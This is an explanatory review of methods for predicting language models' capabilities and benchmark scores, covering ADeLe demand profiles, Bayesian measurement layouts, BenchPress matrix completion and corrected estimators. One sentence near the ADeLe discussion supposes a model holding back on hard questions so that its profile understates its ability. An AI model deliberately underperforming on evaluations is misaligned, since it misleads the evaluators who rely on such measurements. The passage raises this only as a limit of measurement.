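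These figures depend on the team's thresholds and on how it translated each benchmark's claims into its own 18 terms. A benchmark in which every question demanded logic at level 3 would fail the team's criteria because the levels don't vary, even though no model could pass it without logic. But it couldn't show the highest level of logic a model can handle, which is what the team wants to know.

The profiles can also explain scores that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. People have used both as tests of reasoning, but GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy and much more knowledge of natural and applied science. The similar scores therefore don't show that the reasoning in the two tests was about equally hard.

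Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. The models that reason before answering were stronger at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The last finding rests on only about 300 questions, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about it.

### Measurement layouts

ADeLe's random forest has to learn from data how abilities combine. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) had earlier specified this by hand in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. They used what they call a measurement layout, a network of formulas that describes how a system's abilities and a task's features together determine whether the system succeeds.

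They wanted to find out why a system fails. Suppose an agent in a simulated room has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls, and doesn't reach it. It may not understand that a hidden object still exists, it may have forgotten which wall to go to, or it may steer badly. If the same agent does well on other tasks that require good memory and steering, the first explanation becomes the most likely.

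Burden and colleagues applied the idea to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs look for rewards in a 3D arena. They used 69 fairly simple tasks. Their layout gives each agent two abilities, navigation and vision, as well as a preference for left or right and a level of random noise. Navigation is harder when the reward is far away or behind the agent, and vision is harder when the reward is small. The layout subtracts each demand from the matching ability and uses a logistic curve to turn the difference into a number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the two numbers, because steering well doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. Leaving noise aside, an agent with 0.9 for vision and 0.5 for navigation would succeed 45% of the time.

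The researchers then use Bayesian inference to estimate an agent's abilities from its results. They start with almost no assumptions about the agent, and an algorithm explores many possible combinations of abilities, favouring those that make the agent's 69 results probable. This gives a range of plausible values for each ability, which the researchers put back through the formulas to predict how the agent will do on a new task. As in ADeLe, an agent's profile depends only on its own results.

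The profiles were most informative for agents in the middle of the table, some of which were noticeably stronger in one ability than in the other. The best agent passed 99% of the tasks, so its estimated abilities were at the top of the scale, and the tasks could not measure how far its abilities extended beyond that. ADeLe has the same problem with strong language models at level 5.

A layout is easier to criticise than a random forest, because anyone can read its assumptions and dispute them. However, building one takes expert labour. Two abilities need only a few formulas, but with 18 demands, experts would have to decide how all of them interact.

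### Capability profiles for workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a job an AI system might take over. They followed ADeLe's approach, using benchmark questions with demand ratings to build capability profiles of six AI systems. However, they wrote rubrics for their own set of 18 capabilities, including memory, control of attention, understanding of space and communication with colleagues.

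Most jobs have no collection of example tasks that could be rated with the same rubrics, and asking staff to rate every task they do would be impractical. Prunty and colleagues instead asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability was for their work. They then scored each system by how strong it was in the capabilities that mattered most.

How important an ability is to a job is different from what level of it the job requires, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose working memory has a tenth of the total weight for some job, but nobody can do the job without it. If the score is a plain weighted average, a system with no working memory and full marks on everything else would score 90%. ADeLe would predict that this system fails, because it compares the level of each ability the job demands with the level the system has.

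The AI systems' scores varied more across capabilities than across model families, and the employees' answers converged on a common core of capabilities. If jobs need similar capabilities and systems have similar strengths, the scores may not distinguish jobs or systems very well. Prunty and colleagues tested their estimation method on synthetic agents. They recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to try in a pilot, not to replace the pilot.

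### Choices behind the scales

Zhou and colleagues chose ADeLe's 18 scales, and they could have chosen others. Prunty and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the ADeLe article, chose a different 18. *Scales++* (2025), which uses ADeLe's ratings to select small sets of test questions, keeps only 16. In the supplement to their *Nature* article on ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture.

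The ADeLe Team replies that the usual alternative, extracting abilities statistically from a table of scores, is less stable. An ability that all current models share, or all lack, doesn't explain any differences in their scores, so this method misses it. One study of this kind found three underlying abilities in language models and another found only one. The team also says that the initial list matters little as long as researchers test how well it predicts.

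That reply supports the predictions better than it supports the list of scales. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predicted success almost as well as all 19, so good predictions can't show that each of the 18 scales measures a separate ability.

The team also chose to treat level 4 as twice the demand of level 2, although GPT-4o only sorts questions into six ordered levels. This choice doesn't affect the random forest's predictions, because its trees only check whether a rating is above or below some level. The fitted abilities do depend on it, so a gap between 4.3 and 4.5 means less than it appears to.

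Using GPT-4o to rate the questions also risks circularity, because GPT-4o was one of the 15 models under test. If it rated questions as demanding whenever it found them hard, its labels would contain hints about its own results. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on new questions, but the labels are unlikely to be the main reason, since it was also the most predictable for the two assessors that never saw the ratings. A more likely reason is that the team had removed the questions on which GPT-4o's answers were hard to grade.

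Prunty and colleagues reply that the rating model applies rules written by people, which is a different task from solving the questions. Changing the rater provides stronger evidence. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar strength, agreement with people was 0.83 and the predictions were about as good. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, agreement fell to 0.74 and the predictions were moderately worse.

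Ratings for learning and abstraction correlate strongly with those on two other scales (above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks they used, and argue that one can still imagine questions that demand a lot of one ability and little of the other. That is a fair reason to treat the abilities as distinct, but it doesn't help estimate a particular model's abilities. If nearly every question that demands abstraction also demands logic, the results cannot show which one a failing model lacks. The predictions could then be wrong for a new task that demands a lot of one and little of the other.

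The most serious limit for current use is that all 15 models in the study came out before the March 2025 preprint, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. A model that answers most level-5 questions correctly gives the assessor few failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for each scale, running from 5 to 10, for questions that now get the top rating. Old ratings would stay valid, but someone would have to find enough questions of that difficulty and a rater who can tell a 7 from an 8.

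ADeLe also counts every wrong answer as a lack of ability, so a model that held back on hard questions would get a profile that understated its ability. *recent progress on the science of evaluations* looks forward to extending the method to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The post is by one of the article's authors, who declares a likely bias in its favour.

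## BenchPress's predictions of missing benchmark scores

ADeLe's predictions require a model's answers to thousands of separate questions, which developers rarely publish. They publish total scores instead, such as 71% on one benchmark and 48% on another, and each developer chooses its own benchmarks. As a result, most cells are empty in a score matrix of models and benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) introduces BenchPress, a Microsoft Research tool that estimates the missing scores from the published ones. If its estimates are good enough, a developer can skip some evaluations, which can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

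### Collecting the scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and collected the scores in their release announcements, technical reports and model cards. These documents usually list competitors' scores too, so the researchers used them to find more models and documents. Public leaderboards filled some of the gaps. By May 2026 the collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. The researchers merged variants of the same model or benchmark, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which covered 23.3% of the remaining pairs.

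The scores come from tests in which developers use different prompts and allow different amounts of reasoning. Changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points. BenchPress therefore predicts performance as it would probably be reported publicly, and a careful tester might measure a different score.

Benchmark scores aren't missing at random. Developers favour popular benchmarks and may leave out results that make a model look bad. BenchPress's creators tested it by hiding published scores and comparing them with its predictions. Users want it to predict unpublished scores, which could be harder.

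Some of the published scores are also easy to predict because their benchmarks overlap with others in the matrix. The researchers merged versions of the same benchmark so that BenchPress couldn't simply infer one version's score from another's. But the matrix still has separate columns for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and its text-only version. It also has separate columns for GPQA, a set of science questions, and its subset GPQA Diamond.

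### Two factors

BenchPress assumes that the matrix is approximately rank 2, which means that two numbers per model, called factors, are enough to describe most of the differences between models. Each benchmark has its own weights for the two factors, and the weighted sum predicts how far above or below average the model will score.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two kinds of evidence for this. They hid some scores, predicted them using different numbers of factors, and found the smallest error with two. Extra factors fit the known scores more closely but predicted the hidden scores less accurately. They also looked for blocks of the matrix with no gaps and measured how much of the variation between models one or two factors could explain.

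| Benchmarks in block | Models in block | Explained by one factor | Explained by two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These blocks are small. Only six models have scores on all 13 benchmarks in the last row. Once the averages are subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain a good part of such a block even if the scores had no special structure.

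The first factor is general strength. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest. The second factor has coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranks above GPT-5.5 on this second factor, so the factor describes where a model's strengths lie rather than how strong it is overall.

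Some other score matrices need more than two factors. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) counted the factors needed to explain 90% of the variation in three matrices. Two were enough for the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A matrix of 263 text-embedding models and 56 tasks needed six. The matrix most like BenchPress's, with 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, needed eight.

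Smola also calls an earlier version of the BenchPress matrix "estimation-limited", because too few of its models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations between benchmarks well. Models may therefore differ in a third or fourth way that matters but that the known scores are too sparse to estimate. If so, two factors would give the best predictions today, but more factors would do better once more scores are available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the two factors as a property of the current matrix that future releases could change. When they held out the newest 17 models together, two factors still gave the lowest error on the scale that BenchPress uses. On the ordinary percentage scale, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

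### From known scores to a missing one

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to the logit scale:

logit(s) = log(s / (100 − s))

A score of 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.8, 98% becomes 3.9 and 99% becomes 4.6. The step from 98% to 99% is much longer than the step from 50% to 51%, which is reasonable because it halves the number of errors. (A few benchmarks don't use percentages, such as the rating from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. BenchPress leaves their scores as they are.)

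It then standardizes each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model on any benchmark, so easy and hard benchmarks are on the same scale.

The prediction in standardized units is a sum of four terms:

prediction = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + rank-2 correction

Standardization sets every benchmark's mean to zero, so the overall mean and the benchmark offset are also zero. The model offset is the average of the model's known standardized scores. The correction adjusts for the model's particular strengths by multiplying each of the model's two numbers by the benchmark's matching weight and adding the results.

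BenchPress finds these numbers by alternating least squares. It starts with random weights for the benchmarks and solves for the model numbers that best reproduce the known scores. Then it holds the model numbers fixed, solves for better weights, and repeats the two steps. A penalty on large values keeps it from fitting noise, and the final prediction is the average of ten runs with different random starts.

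Suppose a model's offset is 0.4, its two numbers are 0.5 and −0.2, and the benchmark's weights are 0.4 and 0.5. The correction is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and adding it to the offset gives a standardized prediction of 0.5. If the benchmark has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the logit scale, BenchPress reverses the standardization to get 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. It then reverses the logit with the S-shaped curve from item response theory, which gives a predicted score of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%. Without the correction, the prediction would have been 66%.

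The offset compares a model only with other models that took the same benchmarks. A weak model that has taken only old, easy benchmarks may therefore look average. On a new benchmark that only strong models have taken, the offset would again put it near the average, which is far too high. The correction term can correct this error only if enough models have taken both kinds of benchmark.

### Errors and rankings

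Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and compared how well 84 combinations of seven transforms and twelve prediction methods predicted them. The combination they chose for BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing the benchmark's average. Some regression methods were as accurate as BenchPress but could not predict roughly a fifth of the hidden scores, because too few models had been tested on the necessary pairs of benchmarks.

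In August 2026, when the matrix had grown to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's median error was 4.4 points. BenchPress was also more accurate than guessing each benchmark's median score on matrices built from two other public collections of results. Its error was 2.9 points against 4.1 on HELM, and 2.9 against 7.0 on Every Eval Ever.

For someone choosing between models, how the models rank may matter more than their scores. The researchers took pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one of the two scores hidden, and checked whether the completed matrix ranked the better model higher.

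| Smallest true gap between the two models | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Any difference | 83.8% |
| 1 point | 86.3% |
| 2 points | 88.0% |
| 5 points | 92.1% |

The order is least reliable when scores are close, as they often are among the leading models. The researchers also shortlisted the top 10% of models on each benchmark, using predictions for the hidden scores. For the median benchmark, the shortlist contained 72% of the models that belonged on it. A buyer who used such a list to find the best model for a task would fairly often miss a good candidate.

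### Five scores from a new model

To predict a new model's scores, BenchPress needs its results on some other benchmarks, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos call probes. They chose the probes one at a time, always adding the benchmark that reduced the error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. With these five, the median error over the whole matrix was 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for five cheaper benchmarks, mostly in science, mathematics and coding.

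The search for probes found a set of five with an error of 4.55 points, close to the 4.47 of the best set among all 53,130 possible sets of five from the 25 cheap benchmarks. But the researchers chose and tested the probes on the same matrix, so 3.93 points is an optimistic estimate of the error for models outside it. For ranking, the first probe gives most of the benefit. BenchPress correctly ordered 78.9% of pairs at least five points apart with GPQA Diamond alone, and 88.9% with ten probes chosen for ranking.

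Smola selected benchmarks using one set of models and tested the predictions on another. One of the best methods scored a selection by how strongly each benchmark correlated with the most similar benchmark selected. Given three nearly identical chemistry tests, for example, it would choose one to represent all three. Methods that select the most informative benchmarks did worse, partly because they tend to pick tests that are unlike the others and so don't help predict them. Once the benchmarks were chosen, low-rank completion of the kind BenchPress uses was not significantly better than a simple linear prediction from the correlations.

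Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test with 27 models released between January and November 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier. They then gave it one, five or ten randomly chosen scores from the new model and used it to predict the rest. The median error for the typical model was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

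However, they count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, which lowers the median as more scores are revealed. The table shows the effect in five of the 27 models.

| Model | Known scores | Error after 1 | Error after 5 | Error after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
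| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 known scores, so after ten are revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zero. The median, the eleventh value in order, is therefore the smallest of the eleven errors on unrevealed scores. After ten reveals, all six models with fewer than 25 known scores have median errors below two points, while the three with the most known scores have median errors above four.

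The typical model in this test has 34 known scores. With ten zeros among them, the reported median is near the 30th percentile of the real errors. If the real errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their median would be about 9.5 points after one score, 6 after five and a little under 5 after ten. This is a rough correction, but it suggests that the ten-score figure should be nearly twice as high. The first few scores from a new model still help a great deal. (The same counting flatters the results for the five probes, though less, since an average model in the matrix has 31 known scores and at most five of them are probes.)

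The test leaves out some hard cases. BenchPress can't predict a score on a benchmark that no earlier model had taken, and the researchers dropped such scores from the results. They also required more than 20 known scores per model, which excludes the models with few scores, for which predictions would be most useful.

The 27 new models include GPT-4.1 nano and other small models, so not all of them were stronger than their predecessors. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how well BenchPress extrapolates to stronger models than the release dates suggest. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* found that, within single benchmarks, predictions get markedly worse for models stronger than the source models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos concede that observational scaling laws, which use a few general measures of capability, are better suited to extrapolating to stronger models.

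### When the predictions are worse

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons why some scores are harder to predict than others, in some cases by removing data and measuring how much the error grew. Predictions for a model got worse when they removed its closest peers, the models whose scores correlated with its own at 0.95 or higher, and when fewer of its own scores were known. To test the effect of age, they divided the models into thirds by release date and predicted scores for the newest third from three revealed scores per model. The error was larger when BenchPress had learned from the oldest third than from the middle third.

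Predictions were worse for benchmarks that few models had taken, that no other benchmark closely tracked, or that had widely spread scores. Removing all benchmarks on the same topic made no clear difference, and neither did removing all other models from the same developer. BenchPress seems to need models and benchmarks with similar scores, regardless of developer or topic.

These similarities can be unreliable. The median benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with the benchmark most similar to it. But this is the highest of more than a hundred correlations, some based on only five models, so it will often be large by chance. GDPval, which tests professional work, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, which tests web search. Only five models, all leading ones, have scores on both, and the researchers warn against concluding that one skill predicts the other.

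### Trust scores and intervals

BenchPress also estimates how reliable each prediction is. A small neural network produces a risk score by predicting the size of the error from two kinds of information. The first is how much the predictions of other good methods differ for the same cell. The second is how much support the cell has in the matrix, including the number of known scores for the model and for the benchmark, and the correlation with the closest peer.

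Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the median error fell from 4.6 points over all hidden cells to 3.10 for the most trusted 60% and 1.83 for the most trusted 20%. The spread of scores is one of the network's inputs, so part of this improvement probably comes from benchmarks on which most models score about the same. Predictions for those benchmarks are accurate but do little to distinguish models.

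BenchPress turns risk scores into intervals using a method called conformal prediction. For each cell with a known score, it divides the prediction's actual error by its risk score, then finds the ratio that 90% of these cells stay below. If that ratio is 3, a new prediction with a risk score of 4 gets an interval of 12 points on either side.

The 90% intervals were about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 69% would come with a range from roughly 55% to 82%, which would often include the scores of several competing models. The intervals get narrower with more data. In a separate experiment with 80% intervals, the width fell from 32 points when five models' scores on the benchmark were known to 23 points when 20 were known. The share of hidden scores inside the intervals stayed very close to 80%.

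This calibration is good, but conformal prediction can guarantee it only if new cells resemble the ones used to set the ratio. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked it on hidden scores of models already in the matrix, not on the newly released models. For a model with no close peer, the risk score should rise and widen the interval, but it is unknown whether it would rise enough for a model stronger than any before it.

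Using models' answers as well as their scores could reduce the errors. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, point out that score-completion methods ignore these answers. Their own method converts questions and answers into embeddings and counts two models as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, even when the models took different tests. In the best case, combining this method with low-rank completion reduced the average error by 28%, from 9.6 to 6.9 points. In another collection of results, with 93 models, the reduction was only about 5%. The method requires stored answers, which most public leaderboards don't include.

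### GPT-5.5 as a predictor

A language model can also guess a missing score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the known scores of a target model and the results of its five closest peers, including their scores on the benchmark in question. One version of the prompt used the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other replaced them with labels such as "Benchmark A". They tested GPT-5.5 on the same hidden scores as BenchPress.

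| Predictor | Names shown | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | No | 4.63 |

GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress when it wasn't shown names, though it needs a paid query for each batch of cells. Showing it the names reduced its error by 1.2 points.

Every score in the matrix is public, so GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of them in training. But names also help in legitimate ways, since someone who knows that a benchmark is very hard, or that a developer concentrates on coding, can make a better guess without having seen the score. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The difference matters for new models, because general knowledge about a benchmark would still help predict their scores, but there would be no scores to remember. A fairer test would use only results published after GPT-5.5's training data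 ends.

### Predicting from a description alone

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test for the harder problem of predicting a score on a benchmark before anyone has built it. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, data, scoring and prompting method, leaving out the benchmark's name and all reported results. Another model then read the description and predicted a score from 0 to 100.

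GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024. Always predicting the average score would have given an error of 21.4 points. For results from 2025, published after GPT-5's training data ends, the error was 14.8 points. GPT-5 was also off by 15.0 points on 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Memory of published scores is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success, although GPT-5 could have learned a lot about GPT-4's general strengths in training. It would not have that advantage when predicting scores for a newly released model, which Park and colleagues did not test.

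These are mean errors, while BenchPress's 4.6 points is a median, which large misses affect less, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The errors are still large enough that a benchmark with a predicted score of 60% could be fairly easy or quite hard. People also find the task difficult. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same descriptions, with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average score.

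GPT-5 did better at predicting which of two subsets of the same benchmark would be harder, and its accuracy rose with the true gap between them. A researcher with several designs for a new test could use these comparisons to decide which to try first. The predictions also respond to design details. When Park and colleagues changed the number of answer options in 50 descriptions, the predicted score fell every time as the options increased. They didn't build the altered tests, so they couldn't check whether the real scores would have fallen by as much.

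They also examined the 100 largest errors on tasks scored by accuracy. In about a third, the predictor had stayed too close to the score expected from guessing. In another third, it had underestimated how errors accumulate over several steps of reasoning. Even if a description makes each step of a ten-step task sound easy, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will complete the whole task only 35% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

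## Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

BenchPress estimates a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. An evaluator who can run part of the benchmark can estimate the full score more directly from the new model's answers to, say, 50 of the 1,000 items. Researchers call this benchmark prediction. It can save a lot of computing time, since testing one 176-billion-parameter model on the HELM benchmarks took 4,200 GPU hours.

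Most methods use the complete results of earlier models to choose the 50 items or to interpret the answers. But evaluators most want to test new models, which are often stronger than all the earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined this case in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, including school mathematics, law and ImageNet, with results from more than 80 models on each. The methods could use every source model's result on every item, but only 50 results from each target model.

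### Estimating a score from 50 answers

The simplest method is to test the target model on 50 randomly drawn items and report the share it gets right, without using results from earlier models. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, this share has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and misses the true accuracy by about 4.5 points on average.

Anchor-point methods use a clustering algorithm to sort the benchmark into 50 groups of items that the source models tend to get right or wrong together, then pick the most central item in each group. If the target model correctly answers an item that represents a group of 40, it gets credit for all 40. The estimate is therefore the average score on the 50 chosen items, weighted by group size.

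Other methods use item response theory to estimate the probability of success on each untested item from the 50 answers, then use those probabilities to estimate the full score. One version, GP-IRT, averages this estimate with an anchor-point weighted average.

Zhang and colleagues added a method that is simpler than most of these. It draws 50 items at random and uses the source models, whose full scores are known, to fit a weight for each item so that the weighted sum of a model's 50 answers comes as close as possible to its full score. The fit is a ridge regression, which penalises large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. The evaluator then applies the same weights to the target model's answers to estimate its full score.

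### The same methods inside and outside the range

In the interpolation test, Zhang and colleagues chose three quarters of the models at random as source models and used the rest as targets. In the extrapolation test, the source models were the weaker half and the targets were the strongest 30%. They repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points across the 19 benchmarks. Its last row shows the results for a method that corrects its own predictions.

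| Method | Interpolation, 50 items | Extrapolation, 50 items | Extrapolation, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Anchor points (weighted average) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

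In interpolation, regression on a random sample reduced error by an average of 37% compared with the plain mean. Picking the best of 10,000 random samples increased the reduction only to 42%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how the 50 answers relate to the full score rather than from choosing the items carefully.

In extrapolation, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain mean. The corrected estimator was the only method with a lower average error than the plain mean, and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Testing the new model on 200 items instead of 50 more than halved the plain mean's error but reduced the regression's by less than a fifth, so most of the regression's error was systematic bias.

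Zhang and colleagues also claim that the plain mean beats every other method, even in interpolation, if it gets twice as many items. Their averages support this for extrapolation but not for interpolation, where the plain mean had an error of 3.3 points with 100 items and regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50.

### Why stronger models break the predictions

Ridge regression pulls a model's estimated score towards the source models' average, because an unusually good result on 50 items is often partly luck. Suppose that average is 50% and the fitted weights keep 70% of any difference from it (both numbers are invented). A model that gets 60% of the sample right receives an estimate of 57%, which is sensible. A new model that gets 90% right receives an estimate of 78%, even if it would also get 90% of the whole benchmark right.

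Zhang and colleagues explain the failures more generally, by how similar the target model is to the source models. Two models agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. The measure compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one model gets 80% of the items right and another gets 60%, and their successes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%, of the items. If they actually agree on 78%, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.5. A target model's similarity is the average of its similarities to all the source models.

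For nearly every method except the plain mean, targets with lower similarity tended to have larger errors. For regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. Correlations of this size can be fairly weak, so similarity may explain only a small part of any one model's error.

A gap in accuracy alone can make similarity low. A model with 90% accuracy and one with 50% can agree on at most 60% of the items, and since chance agreement is 50%, their similarity can't exceed 0.2. By this measure, a much stronger model is always unlike its predecessors, even if its developer built it in the same way.

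A better regression has the same weakness. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose items that are informative about the source models' full scores but overlap little with one another. They then use kernel ridge regression, which accounts for pairs of items as well as single ones, because getting two particular items right may be more informative than the two successes taken separately.

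They tested this method on seven benchmarks, using 30 source models and a tenth of each benchmark's items. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The share of pairs in the wrong order can be calculated from the rank correlations they report.

| Method | Error, interpolation | Error, extrapolation | Wrong order, interpolation | Wrong order, extrapolation |
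|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression on selected items | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Plain mean of random items | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| Corrected estimator | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

Kernel regression went from the best method in the table to the worst. It also became much worse at ranking models, so a developer couldn't rely on it even to choose the better of two new models. Using the weakest 70% of models as sources, instead of the weakest half, only reduced its error to 8.6 points.

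Part of the problem is that the method favours items of medium difficulty, which best separate the source models. A much stronger model may get all of these right, in which case its answers can't show how much stronger it is. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their selected items for models much better or worse than the sources. They designed the method for more routine work, such as comparing versions of a model during development, where the earlier models can cover the range of scores.

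Prediction error depended far less on whether the target model came from an unfamiliar developer than on whether it was stronger than the source models. When Bowyer and colleagues excluded a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, from the source models and used it as the target, the error of kernel regression stayed at 1.9 points. But all the families came from the same public leaderboard, so the result may not extend to a new kind of architecture.

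### The corrected estimator

The corrected estimator uses predictions without trusting their overall level. Suppose a benchmark has N items and the evaluator has tested the new model on n of them. The full score is a weighted average of two accuracies:

full score = (n/N) × accuracy on tested items + ((N − n)/N) × accuracy on untested items

The evaluator knows everything here except the accuracy on untested items. One way to fill the gap is to insert the predictor's average for those items. But the evaluator can also compare the predictor with the truth on the tested items, and assume that it makes the same average error on the rest:

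accuracy on untested items ≈ predicted on untested + (observed on tested − predicted on tested)

Putting this into the formula for the full score and collecting terms gives the corrected estimator:

estimate = observed on tested + ((N − n)/N) × (predicted on untested − predicted on tested)

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model on 50 random items from a 1,000-item benchmark, and it gets 40 right, an accuracy of 0.80. The predictor is the pass rate of earlier models on each item, which averages 0.70 on the tested items and 0.62 on the other 950. Filling in the untested items with these predictions gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.629. Correcting for the predictor's error on the tested items gives 0.80 + 0.95 × (0.62 − 0.70) = 0.724.

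The estimate of 0.629 is probably too low because it assumes the new model is no better than its predecessors on the untested items, even though the new model beat them by ten points on the tested ones. The plain mean of 0.80 is probably too high because the sample happened to contain items that were easier for earlier models than the rest. The corrected estimate adjusts for both problems.

Statisticians call the general method augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. The propensity is an item's chance of selection. An item twice as likely to be selected counts half as much, and when all chances are equal the weights cancel out. "Augmented" refers to the added predictions. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that a closely related method, which AI researchers call prediction-powered inference, is equivalent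 to the difference estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics.

Zhang and colleagues fit a separate predictor for each target model, using its results on the 50 tested items and the source models' results on the same items. If such a regression has a free intercept, it already includes the correction, because its predictions for those 50 items average 0.80. The pass rates in the example come from outside the sample, so they could be ten points too low.

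### Why the correction needs random selection

The correction assumes that the predictor's average error on the tested items matches its average error on the untested ones. Random selection makes this true on average, because every item had the same chance of ending up in either group. It doesn't matter why the predictor is wrong or how strong the new model is. If the predictions are ten points too low over the whole benchmark, the tested items will show an error of about ten points, give or take the luck of the draw. (When the predictor is itself fitted to the tested items, this holds only approximately, but the estimate still approaches the true score as the number of tested items grows.)

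Suppose the evaluator had instead tested the 50 shortest questions, and the new model was better than its predecessors only on short questions. The formula would then add ten points to the predictions for 950 questions on which the model had no advantage, and the evaluator could not detect the mistake from the 50 answers.

Kawano and colleagues show the danger of treating a biased sample as random. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated language models' responses from 1 to 100, and drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. They then estimated average satisfaction without correcting for this. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference did not fix the problem, because the predictor's errors on the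 sample did not represent its errors on all responses. Companies that mostly review conversations users complain about may have the same problem.

### Why the gain shrinks for unfamiliar models

Random selection keeps the corrected estimate from being systematically wrong, but only a good predictor makes it more precise than the plain mean. The gain in precision depends on how well the predictor separates the items the new model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the correlation between predictions and results is 0.6, the variance of the estimate can fall by up to about 36% (the square of the correlation) and the typical error by 20%. With a correlation of 0.3, the typical error falls by only about 5%.

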